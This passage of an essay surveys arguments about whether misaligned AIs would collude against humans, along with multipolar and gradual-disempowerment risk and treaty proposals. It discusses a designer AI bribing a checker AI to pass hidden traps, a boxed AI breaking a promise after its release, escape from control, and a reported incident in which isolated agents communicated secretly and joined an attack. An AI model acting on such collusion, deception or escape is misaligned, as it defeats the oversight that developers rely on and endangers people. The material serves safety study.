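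Löb's theorem can lead programs to defect as well as to cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although this rule seems more cooperative than FairBot's, two such programs each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. The outcome depends on what the programs do when they find no proof, so being good at proofs is not enough to make agents cooperate.

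### The designer and the checker

In item 35, Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to a safety scheme in which one AI checks another's work. Developers ask a designer AI for something too complex for them to understand, and a checker AI inspects the result for traps. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The developers hope that the checker, which has no interest in staples, will report any trap it finds.

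Yudkowsky answers that the designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, even if it doesn't know what the checker wants. The checker approves a design only if it can verify this commitment by examining the designer. A designer that planned to keep everything would fail the inspection, so it does better by making the commitment sincerely. The checker has to understand the designer's reasoning in detail, which Yudkowsky says rules out AIs of only human-level intelligence.

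He also gives a version for readers who doubt logical decision theory. The designer hides code in its design for a new superintelligence, which is built to divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker can see what the code will do, but the developers cannot. The checker can then rely on a mechanism it has inspected instead of trusting the designer.

The developers could reward the checker for honest reports, but they can hardly match half the universe. A checker that always wants more paperclips would therefore prefer the designer's offer. A checker with limited wants, or one that suspects the situation is a test, might prefer the smaller and safer reward.

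### Why the bargain excludes humans

Soares thinks people misunderstand logical decision theory when they hope that AIs that cooperate with one another on principle would cooperate with humans too. An agent that follows the theory cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, which requires the other party's choice to depend on the agent's.

He illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts \$1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, holding \$1,000, untouched. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, taking only the closed box is better on average when

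$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1-p) \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000,$$

that is, when $p$ is above 50.05%. An agent following logical decision theory then leaves the \$1,000 behind. But if someone has filled the closed box regardless of what the agent will do, the same agent takes both.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 2 when defecting would have earned it 3. Barasz and his co-authors improved on it with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and his co-authors defend this with the example of a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, though nobody thinks they should repay it by infecting their friends.

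Soares argues that humans are in much the same position as the unconditional cooperator. Suppose a group of people has locked up an AI that wants only paperclips, and the AI offers them half the universe for its release. They study it, estimate a 50% chance that it will pay, and decide that an average of a quarter of the universe is better than they would get from the next AI. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise and doubles its paperclips by breaking it. To make a real trade, the humans would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it was going to pay. Soares thinks people who understood minds that well could build an AI that shared their values, and would not need the trade. He also expects that a real superintelligence would escape without bargaining.

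Perhaps the AI could spare something small. A star system is only about $10^{-24}$ of the reachable universe, so even a tiny chance that the humans had really checked might make the gift worthwhile. Soares replies that a superintelligence could put that chance below $10^{-24}$, since doing so takes only about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide. His reply is less convincing if extra resources eventually stop being useful to the AI. He grants that a smaller gift is easier to get, but he still expects humans to get nothing.

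All this assumes that none of the AIs cares about people. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a case where each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single dominant AI would then probably be misaligned, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be aligned. They think the large population would be safer for humans, and add that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. But they acknowledge that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

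The calculation assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. Companies that train AIs by similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes, in which case the aligned share could easily be zero. But if the AIs' chances of being aligned are even partly independent, item 34 describes only the worst case, since an aligned AI could bargain on humanity's behalf.

### Alliances without decision theory

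A later case for expecting misaligned AIs to ally relies on common sense rather than proofs or logical decision theory. It compares humanity to a tribe whose land two rival colonial powers have just reached. The powers hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. But the two powers share a history and meet constantly, while the tribe talks to each only occasionally. One power hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, its rival grows suspicious and makes a better offer, and the two end up dividing the land. Even without loyalty to each other, the powers can reach this deal if they communicate faster and more richly with each other than with the tribe.

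This version is easier to believe because people have often behaved this way, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Faster communication gives the powerful an advantage in bargaining, but it does not make them a single agent. The small states in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison also sometimes get a place in the coalition.

*Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), by the blogger Peter McCluskey, responds partly to items 34 and 35 and partly to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book that predicts a variety of AIs will check and balance one another as the branches of the American government do. McCluskey points out that those checks work because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and that AIs will probably have better tools for colluding. He compares humans to cats, which have trained people to feed and pet them but cannot influence the conversations in which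 people agree to have them spayed.

He expects the truth to lie somewhere between Yudkowsky's view and Foresight's, and finds it frightening that he can't tell which is closer. He thinks checks and balances would at best leave humans in a precarious position. He gives Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion a 50% chance of working, meaning only that they would buy time to find something more stable. These proposals include using many different critics and giving each AI only the information its task requires.

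### Obstacles to a bargain

Barasz and his co-authors asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They called the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and warned that the computations might be intractably long. Trained networks make both difficulties worse. A network is a huge collection of numbers, with no line of code that specifies when it will cooperate, and companies often keep those numbers secret. McCluskey adds that an AI might deceive others about what code it is running, and may not have an explicit utility function to merge with another's.

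Yudkowsky does not require proofs, however, and writes of AIs reasoning about probability distributions over each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a program that uses no proofs. It cooperates outright with 1% probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and all the earlier ones then copy that move. An agent can simulate a network in this way even if nobody can analyse it, but only if the agent has a copy of it.

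Partial knowledge of one another may also be enough for AIs to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a belief about which opponent they face. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. This makes item 34 more plausible for real systems, but it also means developers could reduce collusion by limiting what AIs can learn about one another.

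Without such knowledge, even agents with nearly identical goals can fail to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AIs that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower choice determines the quality of the service. Both care about that quality but get a small bonus for choosing the lower level. If both choose 7, each gets a payoff of 9, but one that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on down to 0, where each gets 2. Typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff also end up at 0. The AIs or their designers would therefore have to bring about cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that program equilibrium theory leaves out how an agent would learn to cooperate.

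AIs that could trust each other would still have to agree on the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. This problem does not show up in the prisoner's dilemma because only one outcome there is fair and good for both. Barasz and his co-authors leave open what happens when three agents must divide a prize by majority vote. If they start with a third each, two of them can agree to take half each. The third can then offer one of those two 60% and keep 40%. Under every possible split, some pair could do better together, so reading each other's code does not tell the agents which split to settle on.

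A defender can answer that war would destroy much of what the AIs are fighting over, so they have a strong reason to agree on how to divide it. Humans have the same reason and still fight wars, though they cannot verify one another's promises as these AIs supposedly could. If bargaining failed, the claim that the group acts as one agent would be false, but this would not obviously help humanity, which might be caught in the fighting.

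Another difficulty is that items 34 and 35 concern AIs far above human level, and McCluskey doubts that AIs of roughly human intelligence will cooperate so closely. Developers may therefore be able to use AIs against one another for a while, although he is unsure how much that would help. The AIs may also reach the higher level one at a time. The first to reach it would be as unable to make a verified bargain with the other AIs as with humans, so the others would have a reason to side with humans against it.

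### The case for a lasting plurality

In January 2026 Beren Millidge argued that a lasting plurality of AIs is more likely than a single ruler. To leave its rivals behind permanently, the leading AI would have to double its capability much faster than they could catch up. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, and Millidge thinks the returns on added resources are probably diminishing, so in a close race the leader would train few successors before its rivals began training theirs. He expects the rivals to combine against the leader, as players do in strategy games, and produce a fairly stable oligopoly. METR's later finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace weakens his point about slow cycles, but not his point about close races if rivals speed up as well.

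Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express the importance of the lead as an inequality. In their simplest model, one AI wins if

$$T_{\text{attack}} < T_{\text{lag}} + T_{\text{defence}},$$

where the terms are the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, the time by which the second AI trails it, and the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. With average values of 6, 60 and 3, a single winner is almost certain. With 30, 15 and 3, its probability is about 0.3%.

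Item 34 is compatible with there being many AIs, since it concerns twenty of them. Millidge himself suggests that AIs in a stalemate could agree to share the universe in proportion to their power, which he calls an obvious equilibrium. Humans would get little from such a deal unless some of the AIs cared about them.

Millidge's argument conflicts more directly with the idea of a first critical try. If no AI can seize control, developers can learn from the first one's faults and do better with later ones. Aligned AIs could also contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals, if attacking is not much easier than defending. That requires enough of the AIs to be aligned, so his argument still makes alignment necessary, but less of an all-or-nothing problem.

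### The agents incident of July 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Duclaux and his co-authors note that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for the individual agent.

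Most of the agents were probably copies of one model. OpenAI says an internal research prototype "primarily drove" the incident, although noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the experiments involved several models.

Copies have an easier route to cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that an agent facing a near-copy of itself can expect the copy to decide as it does, which gives it a reason to cooperate without any proof or treaty. If the copies also want the same result, they may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that gives up its own run to help another still gets what it wants.

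The incident is therefore weak evidence that AIs with different goals would strike the bargain in item 34. It does show that developers can fail to keep AIs apart, which they would have to do to limit what the AIs know about one another. If the designer and the checker are copies of the same model, the developer also cannot rely on their having opposed goals, and the two could collude without having to divide anything.

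## Why systemic accounts are treated as secondary

Some critics think humanity could lose control without any AI plotting or disobeying, so whether AIs would collude matters less to them. Researchers close to MIRI mostly accept that humanity could lose control this way, but they treat it as secondary because they expect a misaligned AI to kill everyone sooner. They also think systemic failures are ordinary misalignment spread across many systems, and they doubt that political agreement would solve the technical problem.

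### Services, the production web and gradual disempowerment

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether anyone needs to build a general agent. In Soares's paraphrase, engineers would instead split AI into separate services. Each would handle a fragment of a problem, and none would have its own goals about the future. The services would communicate in a language expressive enough to be useful but too limited to make them dangerous. If society can get most of the benefits of superintelligence this way, the single-agent model describes a machine that nobody needs to build, and safety depends on how people combine and govern the services.

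*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same end whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than keeping one member away.

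His main story is the "production web". Companies adopt AI management assistants because firms that refuse fall behind. Firms in materials, construction and utilities become almost fully automated and trade with one another faster than regulators can follow. They give their workers generous retirement packages and sell people cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

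Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind. The ending is the same each time because the competitive pressure to produce more remains. He doesn't offer this as a replacement for thinking about agents. One could prevent the disaster by giving every AI a strong enough preference against human extinction or by reducing that pressure, and he considers both kinds of work valuable and arguably necessary.

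*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work, workers lose their wages and can no longer threaten to strike, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of further automation. Humans might stay rich for a while as their share of economic power shrinks, or they might be priced out of land and energy. The paper concludes that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent this.

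The process could begin before AIs work on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while humans still take part in it.

### Which danger would come first

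Soares argues that the separate services in Drexler's proposal will either lack what makes intelligence powerful, and so not matter much, or include one with enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Even if the services are safe and useful, he argues, someone else will build a system that isn't divided up. He expects that system's abilities to snowball until it ends the world, before humans and their services can prevent it.

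This argument about timing depends on the sharp left turn. A slow loss of influence over the economy will not have time to matter if one system's abilities grow explosively, but it will if several companies make steady progress over many years. In 2021 Critch estimated a chance of 10% or more that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and a chance of about 3% at most of a takeover by a single power. These were personal judgements, but they show that someone can take extinction seriously and still rank the two risks in the opposite order to MIRI.

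So far, the market has favored general agents over the narrow services Drexler described. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that companies want "AI employees" that can act as independently as human employees can. This demand supports Soares's argument because it makes general agents more likely. But companies want these agents for commercial reasons, and a firm that stuck to narrow services would face the same pressure as the firms in Critch's story.

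Gradual disempowerment could also make a takeover easier, even if the takeover is what finally kills people. If people had already handed over most factories, banks and weapons to AI systems, an AI that tried to seize power would have to seize less.

### Whether systemic failure is misalignment added up

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI has helped support, replied to Critch that his story shows ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants are not pursuing their owners' goals. She saw no reason for the disaster to happen under single-single alignment, in which each AI is aligned to one person or organisation. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, made the same point. He argued that an aligned company could automate, trade and invest as fast as its rivals and still hand the proceeds to its shareholders, and he asked why the shareholders in the story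 end up with nothing.

Critch answered that Kosoy and Christiano were treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, whereas he treats it as a matter of degree. He warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1, because

$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-100} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}.$$

If a million decisions each have a 99.99% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is about 4 in $10^{44}$. But this assumes that the failures are independent. If they all had one common cause, so that either every decision was safe or none was, the chance would still be 99.99%. The calculation also treats a single failure as decisive. On average, a hundred of the decisions would be unsafe, and whether they destroyed anything would depend on how bad they were and whether anyone corrected them. Critch's figure shows why 99.99% shouldn't be rounded up to 100%,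 but it doesn't estimate the danger.

His example of an automated chief executive explains the mechanism better. At first the AI meets regularly with the company's board, which corrects it when it drifts from what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may obstruct.

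Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment, because an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while knowingly taking actions that will kill them is not doing what they want. That seems right if the AI hides where its actions are leading. But if it warned its owners honestly and they overruled it, calling it misaligned blames the AI for a problem with the owners' situation. A perfectly obedient AI would behave the same way, and the owners' problem is that they can't make their competitors slow down too.

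Part of what they would lose by refusing can be calculated. Christiano imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the fall is only about a third, which strengthens his point. Keeping humans alive and comfortable would cost a rich economy very little.

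But this measures the cost of spending money on people, whereas Critch's boards are giving up speed. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* illustrates the difference with two rival teams of humans and AIs. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will be the first, whose humans are no longer in charge. This result depends on the assumption that keeping humans in charge weakens a team enough to decide the contest. That is plausible if AIs can do in seconds what takes a human committee weeks, but less so if humans only need to set the broad aims and keep ownership of the results.

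Kosoy also replied that aligned AIs could solve the cooperation problem themselves. Their owners could have them design AIs that cooperate better, and the AIs would have an incentive to modify themselves in this way if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She thought it plausible that this reduces the cooperation problem to single-single alignment, but said the question needed more research. Another participant asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't simply propose an agreement to their boards and then to one another.

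The researcher Carl Shulman thought governments with honest AI advisers would act in time. The advisers would tell leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them too, and the few governments that mattered would have as strong a reason to cooperate as they have to avoid nuclear war. But he added that the more important coordination problems probably come earlier, between the humans developing AI. Aligned AIs can't help with those problems if competition stops people from building aligned AIs.

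Kosoy's claim that the production web is a story about misalignment does not extend to every danger of having many AIs. She named multipolar problems that might need technical research. AIs that faithfully serve different users could still bring about an outcome that is worse for all those users. An aligned AI may have to compete with unaligned ones that people have already deployed, so safety must not make it less capable. She suspected that this requirement is impossible to meet in its strictest form, in which case aligned AIs would need a substantial head start. Aligning one AI to several people also raises the question of how to balance their goals.

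Kulveit and his co-authors object to the reduction for a different reason. They argue that most AIs will serve the companies and states that own them rather than individual people, and that these institutions serve people less well than they seem to. A company that raises its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live has done its job but harmed its owners. An AI aligned to that company would do the same thing more effectively, and it would still count as aligned in single-single terms because its "user" is the company.

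A critic of the paper replied that people control institutions and want to keep that power. Shareholders and ministers could ask an honest AI whether a proposed change would leave them powerless, and reject the change if so. This is a good reason to expect some humans to stay in control, but they could be a small group, and most people might still lose their influence. One of the paper's defenders doubts that leaders have that much freedom even now, since a prime minister or chief executive who stops serving the institution's needs may not last long.

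In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička raises a sociological objection that does not depend on alignment. He argues that Kulveit and his co-authors describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out how people notice a threat, organise and fight back. Kulveit and his co-authors do discuss resistance, but expect it to fail because the companies that profit from automation will also gain influence over politics and culture. Still, Jedlička is right that past technologies have met organised opposition, so a smooth decline is only one possibility. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

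### What an agreement would buy

Soares judges other people's plans by whether they would help direct an AI that has already made the sharp left turn. In his 2022 survey, at least nine approaches fail this test, most of them technical. One is to train AIs to tell the truth, to which Soares objects that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is a much harder concept than diamond. He warns that he may be misrepresenting the plans he criticises.

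Soares applies the same standard to Critch's "political solutions". He thought the chance of getting AI companies to agree not to race had passed by late 2015. He supports attempts to form an alliance, which he thinks would relieve much of the time pressure, but says its members would still need to prevent outsiders from building a dangerous AI, and its leaders would have to tell good plans from bad ones. He writes that coordination between all countries "can't be done", and suggests that anyone who disagrees should practise on pandemic preparedness. He also doubts that it would be enough, because building an unaligned AGI gets cheaper every year and officials can't recognise a real solution. He does, however, call sufficiently good global coordination "a win condition".

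Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on the truthfulness proposal, replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped that more truthful AI would leave society better able to deal with hard problems, including alignment. The same defence works for many political measures. An institution can't work out how to align a superintelligence, but it can affect who tries, how much time they have and whether anyone listens when they fail.

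Soares expected that, at the previous decade's rate of progress, research like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's would take a century to explain minds well enough to align them. If so, a few more years would make little difference, but a lasting agreement that allowed much more time could make a large one.

### Competition in MIRI's own argument

*AGI Ruin* already relies on a systemic premise. In item 4, Yudkowsky says that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining that ability. In item 5, he rules out building only a weak and safe AI, because somebody else will build a stronger one. He concludes in item 6 that the first developers must use their AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building dangerous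 AI. His example is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, which he uses only to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

The time limit in this argument comes from competition, since a developer with no rivals could wait or keep its AI weak. Yudkowsky says that having only one try would be terribly dangerous even with unlimited time, so competition is only part of his case. But it explains why he expects people to take that one try before they are ready. Critch lists Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, about how societies get stuck in bad arrangements, among the successes of agent-agnostic thinking.

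Yudkowsky states the premise more explicitly in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026. He writes that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the company, Google would replace him, and that if the researcher about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different one a few months later. He adds that shutting down 5% of AI research would only slightly delay extinction. This closely matches Critch's definition, since the process continues regardless of which people carry out the steps. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's management as worse than the other companies' and some of Anthropic's employees as better, but says that "none of this makes a difference".

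### From research to a treaty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) still explains AI risk in technical terms but proposes a political response. MIRI had already announced in 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. The book's online resources include a draft treaty, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team helped prepare.

MIRI's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* also considers a world with many AIs. It describes whether one AI will dominate as a "hard call". It counts any number of copies as a single AI if they don't seriously compete with one another as they grow, so the single-agent model covers many more cases. If there are several AIs, they could respect one another's property and still take everything from humans, much as a farmer can take his hens' eggs without his neighbours considering him a thief.

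MIRI compares human rule over superintelligent AIs to a city of humans whose laws put mice in charge and give them most of the property. It is easy to predict that the humans will take over, though nobody can say when. Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, this argument doesn't depend on a particular villain or date. The main difference is that MIRI assumes the stronger party doesn't care about the weaker one. If the humans were devoted to the mice, the mice might do well without real power, which is why MIRI still puts alignment first.

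In Yudkowsky's summary, the treaty would put the specialised chips that train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. It would have to apply everywhere, and governments would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility. By the standard of item 4, though, a treaty limited to chips would only delay the danger, because better algorithms need fewer chips. MIRI would use the delay partly to look for other ways forward, such as making humans more intelligent so that they can solve alignment themselves.

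The philosopher William MacAskill disagrees with relying so heavily on a halt. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says the book comes closer than he does to staking humanity's future on a single measure. He prefers to try many measures at once, and he expects people to get the future badly wrong even if alignment succeeds. A halt would at least postpone those problems, but it wouldn't resolve how to govern a world full of aligned AIs.

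Governments have since taken small steps towards coordination. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that the White House had announced an agreement by six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September.

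Both steps fall far short of a halt. Talks and an incident channel do not limit how large an AI either country may train, and a company can pass an audit and keep building more capable systems. A halt would require governments to count the chips, supervise them and enforce the rules against anyone who refused to join. So Soares's "can't be done" has not been tested for the kind of agreement he had in mind. The talks do give the two leading AI powers a place to discuss such an agreement, and the incident channel could help them act together after a serious accident.
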